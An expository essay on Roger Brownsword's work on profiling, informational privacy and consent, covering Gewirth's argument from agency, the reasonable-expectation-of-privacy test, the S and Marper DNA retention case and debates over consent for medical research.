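# Roger Brownsword on profiling, privacy, consent and informational interests

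## Roger Brownsword and the idea of an informational interest

Roger Brownsword is a British legal scholar who writes on contract law, legal theory, bioethics and the regulation of technology. He took up his first academic post in 1968 and, according to his profile at King's College London, holds chairs there and at Bournemouth University. In 2007 he became the founding director of TELOS, the King's centre for technology, ethics, law and society. According to the UK government's biography of him, he sat on the Nuffield Council on Bioethics from 2004 to 2010, joined the UK National Screening Committee in 2010, and chaired the Ethics and Governance Council of UK Biobank from 2011 to 2015. UK Biobank holds biological samples from half a million volunteers.

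His chapter "Knowing Me, Knowing You" (2008) deals with profiling, which means drawing conclusions about a person or group from patterns in data and acting on those conclusions. A 2009 chapter discusses consent in data protection law. Another chapter discusses autonomic computing, in which computer systems configure and manage themselves without step-by-step human instruction. In 2019 he published a working paper on informational rights and wrongs, and an article on predictive criminal justice with the legal philosopher Deryck Beyleveld. A collection on the information society, which he edited with Maurizio Borghi, followed in 2023. These works all concern what claims people have over information about themselves, and over the information they depend on, when machines routinely collect, interpret and act on it.

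### Interests, rights and duties

An informational interest is a stake that a person or community has in the gathering, keeping, use, sharing or receipt of information. The law may or may not protect that stake with a right. Lawyers more often begin with rights, but the example of a hospital record shows why the wider term is useful.

Suppose a patient, Anna, has a medical record showing that she carries a gene variant linked to an inherited heart disease, and a nurse sends a copy to her employer. This infringes Anna's informational privacy, her right that others do not obtain or pass on certain information about her without justification. It also breaches a duty of confidence, which traditionally arises from a relationship. The nurse had to keep the result confidential because the nurse learned it while caring for Anna. A burglar who broke into the records room would invade Anna's privacy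 just as badly, but would not betray her trust.

The case is different if nobody leaks anything but a clerk copies another patient's result into Anna's file, which then wrongly shows that she carries the variant. No outsider has learned a secret, so it is hard to find a breach of privacy or confidence. Data protection law still helps her, because it governs the processing of personal data whether or not the data are private. It requires the hospital to keep her record accurate and entitles her to demand a correction. Brownsword makes this distinction in the abstract of *Consent in Data Protection Law* (2009), where he says the European Union's Data Protection Directive takes a rights-based approach to privacy and, separately, to the "fair, accurate, transparent and proportionate processing of personal data".

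The hospital might instead remove the names from thousands of records and give the records to a research team. If the researchers cannot identify Anna, data protection law no longer covers what they hold, and they have learned no private fact about her. She might still object to the purpose of the research or to a company profiting from it, or want to hear about any finding that affected her treatment. Other patients also have an interest in the research going ahead and in its using reliable records. These are informational interests that may have no legal right behind them, and a list of existing rights cannot settle whether they should have one.

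### Opacity and transparency

Privacy and data protection also restrain the powerful in different ways. Serge Gutwirth and Paul De Hert, legal scholars in Brussels, developed the contrast in *Privacy, Data Protection and Law Enforcement* (2006, reprinted 2021). In their account, a democratic constitutional state has two kinds of legal tool for controlling power. Opacity tools mark out a zone in which the state and other people may not interfere. They are usually prohibitions with exceptions, such as the rule that police may not enter a home without a warrant. Transparency tools apply once the law has accepted an exercise of power as legitimate. They make the powerful show what they are doing and answer for it, through access to information, procedures for challenge and independent watchdogs. Privacy is mainly an opacity tool, and data protection is mainly a transparency tool. A rule barring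 insurers from Anna's genetic results would be an opacity tool, while a rule requiring the hospital to tell her what it holds and who has seen it would be a transparency tool.

Gutwirth and De Hert stress that privacy, and so opacity in this sense, need not involve secrecy, because a person can live quite openly and still be free from interference. The line between the two kinds of tool is also blurred. They point out that under the 1995 Directive a person could not sign away her data protection rights even by a valid contract that served her interests, which makes data protection look rather like a fixed limit on power. A contributor to FIDIS, a European research consortium on identity in the information society, went further and objected to contrasting the two at all, because both exist to protect privacy. That is a fair point about their purpose, but they still differ in method, since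 forbidding the hospital to share a file is different from making it account for sharing the file.

Brownsword borrows the terms transparency and opacity from Gutwirth and De Hert and puts them "to a broader use". They use transparency for something citizens demand of those in power, while he also uses it for citizens becoming transparent themselves. In the abstract of *Knowing Me, Knowing You* (2008) he expects "rather more transparency and rather less opacity" in the foreseeable future. As raw data accumulates, he expects it to be turned into meaningful statements that affect people's "agency-based interests", particularly in autonomy and privacy. Anna's genetic result, combined with her age and her shopping, might produce a prediction that she will stop work within ten years. A lender might refuse her a mortgage because of it, but she could also use it to plan her life. Brownsword expects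 people to know more about themselves as well as about one another, and he presents profiling as a source of both benefits and threats.

### The classification of 2023

Brownsword's later work covers far more than profiling. His working paper *Informational Rights, Informational Wrongs, and Regulatory Responsibilities* (2019) grouped the issues by the developments that had upset older expectations. Human genetics had raised questions about a right to know and a right not to know. Big data and machine learning had unsettled how privacy was understood. Hybrid warfare and fake news had raised the question of what wrong a state commits when it uses information technology to interfere in another's democratic process.

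According to the publisher's description, the 2023 collection *Law, Regulation and Governance in the Information Society* sorts informational interests differently, by what they are interests in.

One group of informational interests concerns the integrity of the informational ecosystem, the environment in which people find, exchange and judge information. Vaccines, the subject of one chapter in the collection, provide an example. If fabricated reports about a vaccine circulate widely enough, people can no longer tell good advice from bad, even if they never believed the reports. This damages something people share, and it can happen without involving any individual's personal data.

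Another group of informational interests concerns the accessibility, accuracy and authenticity of public information. Howard Davis writes in the collection about Parliament's attempts to obtain information from an "over-mighty subject". A powerful witness who withholds documents from a parliamentary committee affects the interest in access. A hospital that published false death rates would harm the interest in accuracy, and someone who forged a letter from a minister would harm the interest in authenticity.

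The remaining group, the one closest to privacy, covers each person's ability to control the outward and inward flows of information that relates directly to them. The nurse's disclosure to Anna's employer is an outward flow, and so is the disclosure of someone's transgender history, the subject of a chapter by Samuel Walker. Inward flows are less familiar. An adopted person who wants to learn about her genetic inheritance has an interest in receiving information about herself, while someone else may have an interest in not receiving it. Anna, for example, might have gone to hospital with a broken wrist and not wanted to learn that she was at risk of heart disease, especially if doctors could do little about it. Brownsword and Wale (2017), in *The Right to Know and the Right Not to Know Revisited*, examine both claims through two test cases. The first concerns the 500,000 UK Biobank participants,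 whose samples were about to undergo exome sequencing, a reading of the protein-coding parts of the genome. The second concerns pregnant women who take prenatal tests, and their children.

Interests of this last kind often conflict, because information about one person is often information about another. Anna's brother Ben may carry the same variant. If the hospital tells him, it may serve his interest in knowing but defeat Anna's interest in keeping her result to herself. If Ben would rather not have known, the hospital has acted against both their interests. In the abstract of their introduction to the collection, *Informational Rights and Informational Wrongs* (2023), Borghi and Brownsword remark that people present some informational interests as rights, others as wrongs, and sometimes a cluster of both. The classification helps to identify what Anna and Ben each have at stake, but Brownsword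 needs an ethical theory to rank their claims.

### Three ethical approaches

He works with three candidate approaches, which give different answers about the research use of Anna's record. A utilitarian seeks the greatest overall benefit, and will favour the research if the gain to future patients outweighs the distress to people like Anna. On a duty-based, or dignitarian, approach, some duties bind people whatever they choose, so it might be wrong to trade in genetic information even if Anna were glad to sell hers. On a rights-based approach, the answer depends on whether the use infringes Anna's rights, and within the scope of those rights the decision is hers. Brownsword takes the rights-based approach. Gutwirth, Poullet and colleagues report in their preface to *Reinventing Data Protection?* (2009) that he thinks it fits Europe's commitment to human rights, and that he keeps the right-holder's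 consent as a cornerstone of data protection for the same reason.

A utilitarian can reply that Europe's commitments are only a fact about Europe. Brownsword's deeper answer comes from the American philosopher Alan Gewirth (1912–2004), author of *Reason and Morality* (1978). Beyleveld has spent much of his career defending Gewirth's argument, and Bournemouth University's profile of Brownsword describes more than twenty years of joint work with Beyleveld on a morally driven approach to law.

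### The argument from agency

Gewirth asks what an agent, meaning someone who chooses purposes and acts on them, must accept to avoid contradicting her own understanding of herself as an agent. He calls the claims she must accept "dialectically necessary". He does not try to derive a duty directly from the fact that people have needs. The steps below combine the account in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)* with the version in Beyleveld and Brownsword's *Punitive and Preventive Justice in an Era of Profiling, Smart Prediction* (2019).

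1. Anna acts for purposes, and by acting she treats them as worth achieving. They need not be moral purposes. A burglar has them too.
2. Some conditions are necessary for acting at all, or for acting with any general prospect of success, whatever the purpose may be. Beyleveld and Brownsword call these the generic conditions of agency. Their examples are life and the means to it, enough mental equilibrium to turn a desire into an attempt, and accurate information about the means to one's purposes.
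3. Anyone who wants an end ought to pursue the necessary means or else give up the end. Anna cannot reject this principle and still make sense of herself as pursuing anything. Since the generic conditions are means to every end, she must accept that she ought to defend them, unless she is willing to suffer general damage to her ability to act.
4. Other people can deprive her of these conditions. She must therefore hold that they ought not to do so against her will, and that they ought to help her, if they can, when she wants help and cannot manage alone. To hold this is to claim a right.
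5. Being an agent is sufficient ground for the claim. If Anna said that her right depended on some further quality, such as her intelligence, she would have to admit that without it she would have no right, and step 4 rules that admission out.
6. Ben is an agent as well, so Anna must grant him the same right.

The conclusion is Gewirth's Principle of Generic Consistency: agents must respect the generic rights of the people their actions affect, along with their own.

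Some informational interests follow from this quite directly. Accurate information is itself one of the generic conditions, so the clerk's mistake matters because Anna may choose a treatment, or decide against having children, on the basis of something false. Other interests are harder to derive. Privacy is not among the examples, so a defender would have to show how exposure damages a person's ability to act. The interest in not being told is harder still, because the need for accurate information is a reason to tell Anna about her variant, while her mental equilibrium may be a reason not to. Anna can waive the rights in step 4, however, so she can choose whether to know. When Ben's health is also at stake, the principle gives priority to whichever condition is more necessary for action, and people can disagree about which that is. Brownsword later expanded the idea of generic conditions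 into what he calls the commons conditions, which any community of human agents needs.

### The main objection

Many philosophers accept the argument only up to step 3. In an influential version of the objection, Bernard Williams argued that Anna's need for the generic conditions gives her a reason to protect her own, and Ben's need gives him a reason to protect his. Neither need gives Anna a reason to protect Ben's conditions, because she can often pursue her purposes when he cannot pursue his.

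Beyleveld, in *What Is Gewirth and What is Beyleveld?*, agrees that nobody could derive Ben's rights from Anna's needs, but denies that Gewirthians try to. Anna's needs determine what she must claim rights to. She must claim rights at all because of what understanding oneself as an agent involves, and this is equally true of Ben. Andrew Chitty raised a subtler version of the objection, that Anna need only hold that Ben's agency deserves protection to the extent that her own willingness to act requires it. Beyleveld and Bos (2009), in *The Foundational Role of the Principal of Instrumental Reason in Gewirth's Argument*, deny that the duty to grant rights to others depends on prudence in this way. For Beyleveld, Anna has authority over her own generic conditions because she is an agent, so Ben must have authority over his.

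The whole argument then depends on step 5. A critic can say that Anna was reasoning about her own purposes from the start, so her ground might equally be "being this agent", and that describing it as "being an agent" assumes the impartiality the argument set out to prove. Beyleveld answers that Anna cannot understand herself as this particular agent without understanding herself as an agent. That seems right, but it is less obvious that the general description must therefore be the one that justifies her claim. David Enoch separately asks why anyone should care whether she conforms to what agency involves. Beyleveld thinks the question is incoherent, because to ask it Anna must credit herself with motives for action while implying that she is not an agent.

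Beyleveld and Brownsword accept that the debate with the sceptics continues, and they have a more modest fallback argument for people who already hold some moral view. Anyone who believes that all agents deserve equal concern and respect has already granted that Ben's needs count, so they cannot raise Williams's objection. Beyleveld applies this to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which declares all human beings equal in dignity and rights. He argues that nobody can sincerely grant a right while refusing the means necessary to exercise it, and that the generic conditions are necessary for exercising any right. European privacy and data protection law already recognises human rights, so this argument may be all that Brownsword needs there. It is less certain to persuade utilitarians, who can agree that Anna and Ben count equally but deny that this gives them rights.

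## Profiling and the reasonable expectation of privacy

Accepting that Anna has a right to informational privacy leaves open which information the right covers. English judges usually ask whether she had a reasonable expectation of privacy. Brownsword thinks that, on one understanding of this phrase, the right can shrink as technology spreads. "Knowing Me, Knowing You" appeared in Hildebrandt and Gutwirth's *Profiling the European Citizen* (2008). According to the book's contents list, it begins with the point at which the right applies, contrasts two approaches to a reasonable expectation, turns to the "drift and shift" that one of them produces, and then discusses a dispute over police DNA records. Brownsword's 2009 chapter on consent explains much of the reasoning.

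### When profiling engages the right

Article 8(1) of the European Convention on Human Rights gives everyone a right to respect for their private and family life, home and correspondence. If a police force interferes with that right, Article 8(2) requires the interference to be lawful and necessary in a democratic society for one of a list of purposes, such as preventing crime. If the facts fall outside the right's scope (lawyers say they do not "engage" the right), the police have nothing to justify. A judge who reads the scope narrowly can therefore dismiss a complaint without asking whether the police had a good reason for what they did.

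In the 2009 chapter, Brownsword treats information about a person as private when it is nobody else's business. Medical records are his clearest example, and he thinks an outsider who tried to find out the details of his employment contract would probably infringe his privacy too. But much personal data is not private. He would have no complaint, for example, against someone who found out from Google that he worked at King's College London.

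Profiling makes this line harder to draw, because it can produce a private conclusion from public facts. Rumbold and Wilson, in *Privacy Rights and Public Information*, discuss Samaritans Radar, a web app that a suicide-prevention charity launched in 2014. When a Twitter user signed up, the app scanned the public posts of everyone that user followed for signs of distress or suicidal thoughts. The posts were public, but a conclusion that their author was suicidal would concern the author's health. The app very likely engaged the right to privacy if that right also covers conclusions drawn from the posts, but not if it covers only the posts themselves. Brownsword seems committed to the wider view, since he holds that profiling affects privacy through the statements people derive from data as well as through the data itself.

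### Two approaches to a reasonable expectation

The leading English authority is *Campbell v MGN* (2004), in which the model Naomi Campbell sued a newspaper over its coverage of her attendance at Narcotics Anonymous. Lord Nicholls said that the touchstone of private life was whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy in the facts disclosed.

Brownsword uses the term "practice-based conception" for the view that a reasonable expectation is whatever current practice leads people to expect. A judge who follows it looks at what companies, officials and neighbours ordinarily do with the kind of information in question. His headings name only this approach. The alternative that fits his rights-based ethics starts with what people are entitled to expect, given the interests that privacy protects, and judges the practice by that standard.

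The two approaches give different answers when an organisation announces that it will respect nobody's privacy. A speaker quoted on openparliament.ca, a website that publishes Canadian parliamentary debates, raised this problem. Companies' privacy policies often amount to a warning that the company will collect everything it can and try to make money from it. If clear notice of a practice settles what customers can reasonably expect, a company can defeat their claims by describing its own conduct. On the alternative approach, the notice tells customers what will happen but does not settle whether the company may do it.

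Brownsword's worry about the practice-based conception can be set out as an argument.

1. The right to informational privacy protects a person only where she has a reasonable expectation of privacy.
2. What she can reasonably expect depends on what people and organisations ordinarily do.
3. New technology makes it cheap and ordinary to collect and analyse information that people used to keep to themselves.
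4. As people get used to this, they stop expecting privacy, and judges come to regard anyone who still expects it as unreasonable.
5. The right therefore covers less than it once did, although no parliament or court decided to reduce it.

Suppose Anna buys a watch that records her heartbeat. When such watches first appear, only the wearer sees the readings, and most people would be shocked to learn that an insurer had them. Then some insurers offer a discount to customers who share their readings. In time the discounted price becomes normal, and watchmakers start passing the readings on by default, under terms that few people read. Ten years later Anna's insurer runs her readings through a program that predicts heart disease, and doubles her premium. She complains that her heartbeat is nobody's business but hers. The insurer replies that everyone knows watches send readings to insurers, which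 is a good reply on the practice-based conception. Anna may have a remedy under data protection law, but she no longer has a privacy claim. She lost it partly because other customers agreed to share their own readings, though none of them chose that result for her.

In 2009 Brownsword distinguished two ways in which technology erodes privacy. It erodes privacy in practice when it makes intrusion easier, much as a lock-pick makes burglary easier, although the victim of a burglary can still complain. On the practice-based conception, technology also "erodes privacy in principle", because it moves the boundary of what counts as an intrusion.

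A drift away from privacy is not inevitable, and Brownsword says only that it "can easily occur". Technology sometimes gives people more privacy, as when a phone maker advertises that even it cannot decrypt a customer's phone, and customers may then come to expect this. People also do not always get used to being watched. Pitt-Payne's *Reversal of fortune* describes protests in Britain against the "database state" after public bodies had repeatedly lost personal information. Even without such a drift, it would be odd for the extent of a human right to depend on which products sell well.

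### Where privacy norms come from

A defender of the practice-based conception can answer that privacy norms need a source beyond the idea of agency, because nobody can work out from that idea alone whether neighbours may know one another's salaries. Norway lets its residents look up one another's taxable income, while many British people would hate the idea, and it is hard to believe that either country is mistaken about human rights. Norms also change for good reasons. People now speak openly about illnesses that their grandparents hid, and many are better off for it.

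Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity uses practice more carefully. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate when it fits the norms of the setting in which the person shared the information. Medical norms allow Anna's doctor to send her results to a cardiologist but not to her employer. An insurer could not defeat her claim merely by pointing to a new custom among watchmakers, since settled medical norms might count against that custom.

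Diamantis, in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, argues that contextual integrity would backfire if courts adopted it as a legal standard. He thinks it would systematically favour data-hungry corporations and further reduce the already shrinking protection of privacy. A company powerful enough to change what normally happens in a setting may be able to change the norm as well. Nissenbaum can reply that new practices must also serve the purposes and values of the setting, which in medicine would include patients' trust in their doctors. But a judge who relies on those values to condemn a common practice is no longer deriving the expectation of privacy from practice alone.

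Brownsword can therefore accept that practice fills in much of the detail of privacy, and that this detail may change. But he must reject the idea that a change is legitimate merely because it happened. Norway's rule is backed by a legislature that voters can replace, whereas nobody is accountable for the change that deprived Anna of her claim. This position needs an independent account of which expectations people are entitled to keep, and the argument from agency does not yet supply one. A judge who rejected the insurer's reply would still have to explain why heartbeat data belong with medical records and salaries perhaps do not.

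### S and Marper in the English courts

The dispute over police DNA records began in 2001, when South Yorkshire police arrested an eleven-year-old boy, known in the proceedings as S, and charged him with attempted robbery. A court acquitted him. In a separate case, police arrested Michael Marper and charged him with harassing his partner, but prosecutors dropped the case after the couple reconciled. The police had taken fingerprints and DNA samples from both S and Marper, and refused their requests to destroy them, as English legislation allowed.

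The legal argument turned partly on the difference between a sample and a DNA profile. A sample is physical material that a laboratory could sequence, perhaps revealing sensitive medical facts. A DNA profile is a record used for identification, which the laboratory makes from non-coding regions of the genome. When it matches material from a crime scene, it usually discloses only that a particular person was in a particular place. (Making such a record is not profiling in Brownsword's broad sense, since nobody need predict anything about the person from it.)

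The Court of Appeal in 2002 and the House of Lords in 2004 both found the retention compatible with human rights. Lord Steyn, who gave the leading speech in the Lords, concluded that keeping the profiles either did not engage Article 8(1) or engaged it only very modestly. According to *Marper goes Europe*, an article in the English bar's magazine, Counsel, the Lords left room to reconsider the matter if the samples were put to the wider uses that the campaign group Liberty had described. They also rejected a claim of unlawful discrimination.

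These rulings still stood when Hildebrandt and Gutwirth's book came out on 7 May 2008. Brownsword discusses the case immediately after the drift and shift that he attributes to the practice-based conception. Once the police store a profile from everyone they arrest, retention becomes an ordinary consequence of arrest. If reasonable expectations follow practice, each added profile weakens the next person's claim to have expected otherwise. In the 2009 chapter, Brownsword thought it reasonably clear that keeping the samples engaged privacy, but much less clear whether keeping the profiles did. He wanted the law to define exactly which information the privacy right covers, so his quarrel was not simply that the judges had missed an obvious violation.

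There is also a serious case for retention. Brownsword and Goodwin (2012), in *Technology as a regulatory tool*, a textbook chapter on DNA profiling and *Marper*, begin with two stories from the same day's *Times* in June 2006. One describes a planned network of speed cameras that would identify a car and issue a penalty within minutes. The other concerns a 58-year-old architect whom police interviewed about a theft but did not charge. The DNA sample they routinely took from him matched samples from the scenes of indecent assaults on young girls many years earlier. Brownsword and Goodwin read both reports as celebrations of the technology.

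The architect's case strongly supports taking samples and comparing them with evidence from old crimes, but it gives less support for keeping the samples. The police could have made the same match and then deleted the records of everyone whose sample matched nothing. Indefinite retention helps with crimes that an unconvicted person might commit later, and S and Marper could fairly ask why the police should prepare for future crimes by them in particular.

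### The Strasbourg judgment and its two readings

On 4 December 2008 the Grand Chamber of the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of S and Marper. It held that keeping either the samples or the profiles interfered with private life. It treated concern about future uses of genetic information as relevant to whether there was interference. It accepted that fighting crime was a legitimate aim, but held that the "blanket and indiscriminate nature of the powers" failed to strike a fair balance between public and private interests.

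Mourby (2025) points out in *Private by default* that the Grand Chamber did not use a reasonable-expectation test when it concluded that Article 8 applied. This matters for Brownsword's argument because it shows that a court can decide whether information is private by considering what that information could reveal. On that approach, better technology can widen the right, because the more a laboratory might learn from a stored sample, the stronger the reason to treat storing it as an interference.

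In *After Marper*, an editorial published four months after the judgment, Brownsword (2009) asked whether the Strasbourg court had been entitled to overrule the English judges on proportionality. He thought the answer depended on what kind of rules the court was applying, and offered two readings.

On one reading, the court treated the states that signed the Convention as members of a club and disciplined one that had stepped too far out of line. Much of the judgment supports this reading. The court observed that England and Wales were alone in allowing the systematic and indefinite retention of both profiles and samples from people who had been acquitted or whose cases had been dropped. It also relied on the margin of appreciation, the latitude it leaves to each state, which narrows when the right is more important or when the member states largely agree.

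On the other reading, the court was applying principles that bind every government, whether or not the members of the club accept them. Its references to the United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child suggest this reading. But Brownsword would then have expected the court to pay less attention to whether English law was unusual, and much more to the nature of privacy and its weight against competing rights.

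Each reading calls for a different response. A government that only wanted to obey the club's rules could stop taking and keeping children's DNA, which ministers had already conceded, and otherwise change its policy just enough to stop being an outlier. Denmark allowed the police to keep profiles for up to ten years after an acquittal, and France for up to twenty-five. A government that accepted universal principles would have to ask what respect for privacy required, even if every other state in Europe kept profiles for longer. The lawyer Paul De Hert had praised the judgment as a "breathtaking tribute" to Orwellian ideals, but Brownsword wanted clearer signals from both Strasbourg and Westminster before he would call it that.

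The club reading has the same weakness as the practice-based conception, except that it depends on what governments do rather than what companies and their customers do. If a state's latitude grows as agreement among its neighbours weakens, a few more governments with large DNA databases could have made the English rules look normal and weakened S's case, even though his own situation was the same. Brownsword and Goodwin discuss the judgment again, alongside the surveillance society, in *From law to code* (2012), at the end of their textbook.

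Parliament replaced the rules for England and Wales in the Protection of Freedoms Act 2012. Police must normally destroy DNA samples within six months and delete the profiles of people arrested for minor offences but not convicted. If someone is charged with a serious offence but not convicted, police may keep the profile for three years, and a court can extend this by two. They may keep the profiles of convicted adults indefinitely. For unconvicted people, these limits are much stricter than the Danish and French ones that Brownsword cited, so Parliament did more than the minimum that other European states would have tolerated.

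### Patient data and the hardening of the test

The English courts kept using the reasonable-expectation test after *Marper*. In 2015 Lord Kerr, a Supreme Court judge, warned that the test would restrict privacy rights without good reason if it became inflexible and wholly decisive. Mourby argues that this has largely happened. The Strasbourg court treats reasonable expectations as a significant but not conclusive factor. In *Bloomberg v ZXC* (2022), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that a claimant suing for misuse of private information must establish a reasonable expectation of privacy at the first stage.

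In *W, X, Y and Z* (2015), the National Health Service had passed identifiable patient information to the Home Office. This could affect the patients' immigration status, and so their chances of seeing their families. The Court of Appeal held that the patients had no reasonable expectation of privacy as against the Home Office, because they could have anticipated the disclosure. Mourby objects that this reasoning neglects the purpose of Article 8, which is to protect private and family life.

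In *Prismall v Google*, Andrew Prismall sued on behalf of 1.6 million patients whose records had gone to Google. The High Court struck out the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal upheld this in 2024. Because Prismall was suing for the whole group, the court considered a hypothetical "lowest common denominator" patient and found that this patient had no reasonable expectation of privacy. In both cases, nobody had to justify the disclosure under Article 8(2) because of how the judges approached scope.

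*W, X, Y and Z* is good evidence for Brownsword's worry, since the patients lost protection because they could have foreseen what officials would do. *Prismall* is weaker evidence. The claim failed largely because it was a single claim for a very large and varied group, and the Court of Appeal accepted that patients will normally have a reasonable expectation of privacy in identifiable medical notes. Neither case shows the whole process he feared, in which people adopt a technology, grow used to it and then lose their rights.

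The courts have also sometimes resisted the process. In *Murray v Express Newspapers*, a case about a photograph of J. K. Rowling's young son in an Edinburgh street, the trial judge was strongly inclined to think that routine activities in public carry no expectation of privacy. The Court of Appeal disagreed in 2008 and came much closer to asking what the child was entitled to expect. It held that, subject to the facts, the law should protect a child from photographers who target him, however common such photographs may be.

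Mourby proposes building on such decisions with a presumption that patients have a reasonable expectation of privacy whenever someone uses their identifiable data for purposes other than their care. An organisation that disagreed would have to produce evidence, for example that a patient had already made the information public. The Supreme Court declined in *Bloomberg* to recognise a legal presumption, but that case concerned people under criminal investigation, and Mourby argues that medical confidentiality raises different considerations. The presumption would help patients like those in *W, X, Y and Z* only if judges also limited what could rebut it. If the Home Office could rebut it by showing that such disclosures were routine and widely known, the patients would lose again.

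## Consent in data protection law

Even if a judge accepts that Anna's information is private, Anna can permit someone to use it. Brownsword treats her consent as a procedural justification, meaning that it rests on her agreement, not on whether the act is good in itself. If Anna lets the hospital send her record to a drug company, she cannot later complain that the hospital wronged her by sending it. Her agreement does not show that the research is good or that she was wise to help with it.

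In *Consent in the Law*, Beyleveld and Brownsword (2007) set conditions for the hospital to rely on Anna's agreement. She must have the capacity to decide, and she must signal her consent clearly. Her choice must also be unforced and informed, so it would not count if the hospital refused to set her broken wrist until she signed, or hid the name of the company. What the hospital does must fall within what she authorised, so a patient who agrees to heart research has not agreed to let an insurer see her record.

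Some patients, such as those who are unconscious, cannot meet these conditions. Judges have then asked what the patient would have wanted, let a proxy decide, or considered her best interests. According to *Consent in the Law* (2008), a review of their book in the journal Legal Studies, Beyleveld and Brownsword think such cases tempt judges to invent consent that nobody gave, or to deny people a choice they could have made. Treating an unconscious patient may well be right, but the doctor has to justify it as good for her rather than claim that she agreed.

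### Two fallacies

Brownsword had already criticised the overuse of consent in his 2004 article *The Cult of Consent: Fixation and Fallacy*. The 2007 book names two errors. The Fallacy of Necessity is the belief that "where there is no consent, there must be a wrong". The Fallacy of Sufficiency is the belief that "where there is consent, there cannot be a wrong".

A cancer register is a good test of the Fallacy of Necessity. Registers record everyone in an area who is diagnosed with cancer, so that researchers can follow the disease over time. Martani (2021) describes a continuing debate about whether they should depend on consent. Suppose the people who run a register include a patient called Clare without asking her. They have wronged her only if she had a right not to be included and nothing else justified infringing it. Her consent would have been their easiest defence, but the more important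 rights of other patients might also justify including her.

British researchers offered such a defence in 2002, when they estimated that a consent requirement would cause cancer registers to lose between 4% and 14% of their records. These would be the records of patients who deny that they have cancer, because a doctor can hardly ask them to join a cancer register. In *Response to Fleur Fisher and colleagues* (2002), the researchers called this a likely minimum, because registers would lose more records through the work of obtaining and documenting consent. They cited a small cerebral palsy register in Northern Ireland that had reported losses of 32% to 40%. In *The Risks of Making Assumptions about Consent* (2002), Fleur Fisher and colleagues objected to proposed regulations that would allow compulsory registration in England and Wales. They asked why anyone who accepted the researchers'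 argument would stop at cancer, since it applies to every disease that researchers could usefully study through records.

These figures show that requiring consent leaves a register with fewer records, but Brownsword would need to know how much the missing records harm other patients. A register missing a random tenth of its cases might be almost as useful as a complete one. If patients in denial also tend to seek treatment late, a register without them could mislead doctors about survival, and the case for including Clare without asking her would be much stronger.

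To illustrate the Fallacy of Sufficiency, suppose Anna knowingly and freely publishes her genetic result on a family history website. An insurer finds the page, works out that her brother Ben may carry the same variant, and raises his premium. Anna has no complaint against the website, but Ben may have one, and the website cannot answer it by pointing out that Anna agreed. Whether the website has wronged Ben depends on his rights and on how much weight to give Anna's freedom to talk about her own body.

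### The objection from medical research

English lawyers found the Data Protection Act 1998 clumsy, but doctors and public health researchers were much angrier about it. Brownsword begins his 2009 chapter with their complaints, including the extreme claim that complying with the Act was "killing patients". Beyleveld, in *Conceptualising Privacy in Relation to Medical Research Values*, describes how cancer epidemiologists led by a Professor Peto began campaigning in 2000 for Parliament to exempt all medical research from the Act. They argued that obtaining consent was impracticable and produced poor research, causing unnecessary deaths.

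Brownsword treats the objection to requiring patients' consent for research as a utilitarian one. A patient whose record goes to researchers without her knowledge usually loses very little, while future patients may gain a great deal, so a utilitarian sees no reason to let her refuse. He answers that Europe has committed itself to rights, and that a right that gave way whenever the total benefit was greater would not protect people when they needed it. In his view, researchers may sometimes proceed without consent, but they must show that they are protecting something to which other people have a stronger right.

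This is a sound reply to a utilitarian, but the epidemiologists need not have been utilitarians. Someone could believe that future cancer patients have rights that outweigh Clare's right to stay off a register. *In Defence of informed consent for health record research* (Ploug, 2020) considers an argument from a duty of easy rescue. If people must save a stranger when doing so requires almost no sacrifice, perhaps they must also share their health records. This argument rests on duty, not on a sum of benefits, though Ploug rejects it, along with the arguments that record research does no harm and that consent biases the results. Harmon (2010), in *Review of Reinventing Data Protection?*, may have had a similar point in mind when he wrote that Brownsword challenges the utilitarians and the Kantian advocates of duty "as he understands them".

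Beyleveld's reply to the epidemiologists is one even a utilitarian could accept. He thinks they assumed that privacy can only hinder research. In what he calls the co-operative model, privacy and research often help each other. Patients who trust their doctors tell them the truth, and researchers need true information. Research in turn produces treatments that give people more control over their lives, which is one of the things privacy protects. But this makes the case for consent depend on facts about trust. If patients generally did not mind about cancer registers, a utilitarian could drop the consent requirement, while on Brownsword's view a patient who did mind would still have her claim.

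### Confidentiality instead of consent

Brownsword's other opponents in 2009 were the philosophers Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill, who wanted to protect information mainly through duties of confidentiality. They do not reject consent, which they describe in *Informational privacy and data protection* (2007) as a communicative transaction by which people waive ethical and legal requirements in specific ways. This is close to Brownsword's account, but they disagree with him about which requirements should exist.

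Manson and O'Neill doubt that the law can sort information into private and public kinds, because people can draw private conclusions from public facts, as with Samaritans Radar. They would rather regulate what people do with information that others have entrusted to them. On this approach, the nurse who sent Anna's result to her employer did wrong because of how she obtained it, whether or not a gene variant is a private kind of fact. Their doubt is awkward for Brownsword, who wants a precise legal definition of private information, but he can fall back on the separate right to fair processing.

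His case against relying on confidentiality is strongest for profiling. According to Gutwirth and colleagues, he thinks rights-based consent matters especially when much less visible operators process data and build profiles every day. The nurse knew Anna and owed her a duty, but a data broker that works out Anna's condition from her shopping has never met her, and nobody entrusted it with anything. A duty based on a relationship would bind the broker only if the law extended it to strangers, and it would then work much like a general right.

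The *Source Informatics* case, which Beyleveld discusses, raises the question of who decides how far a duty of confidence extends. A company wanted to buy information on doctors' prescribing habits from pharmacists, who would remove the patients' names, and sell it to drug companies. The Department of Health advised that the pharmacists would still breach confidence if the patients had not consented, and the High Court agreed. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision in 1999. It asked whether the scheme would trouble a reasonable pharmacist's conscience and found that it would not. It was apparently ready to allow the use of prescriptions even from patients who had expressly objected.

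Patients like these have no say, because the test depends only on the conscience of the person who holds the information. Manson and O'Neill are not committed to the court's test, and could argue that an explicit objection should trouble any decent pharmacist. Still, Brownsword's approach starts with the patient, and the pharmacist has to justify overriding her.

### Principle, practice and the smart society

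Other critics complain that consent is far too easy to obtain, and Brownsword largely agrees with them about the facts. In 2009 he said he was defending "a principle that demands that we take consent seriously", and that perfunctory, routine consent, such as ticking a box, falls short of it.

He returned to the subject in *Law, Technology and Society* (2019), whose twelfth chapter deals with the future of privacy, data protection law and consent. In the book, he argues that regulators must first protect the commons conditions for human agency, then the values that their own community treats as fundamental, and only then balance everyday interests. On this scheme, Anna can consent to trade her shopping history for a discount. If her community treats informational privacy as a fundamental right, she can also waive her own right. But neither she nor a majority of her neighbours can consent on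 other people's behalf to surveillance that damages those people's ability to think and act for themselves.

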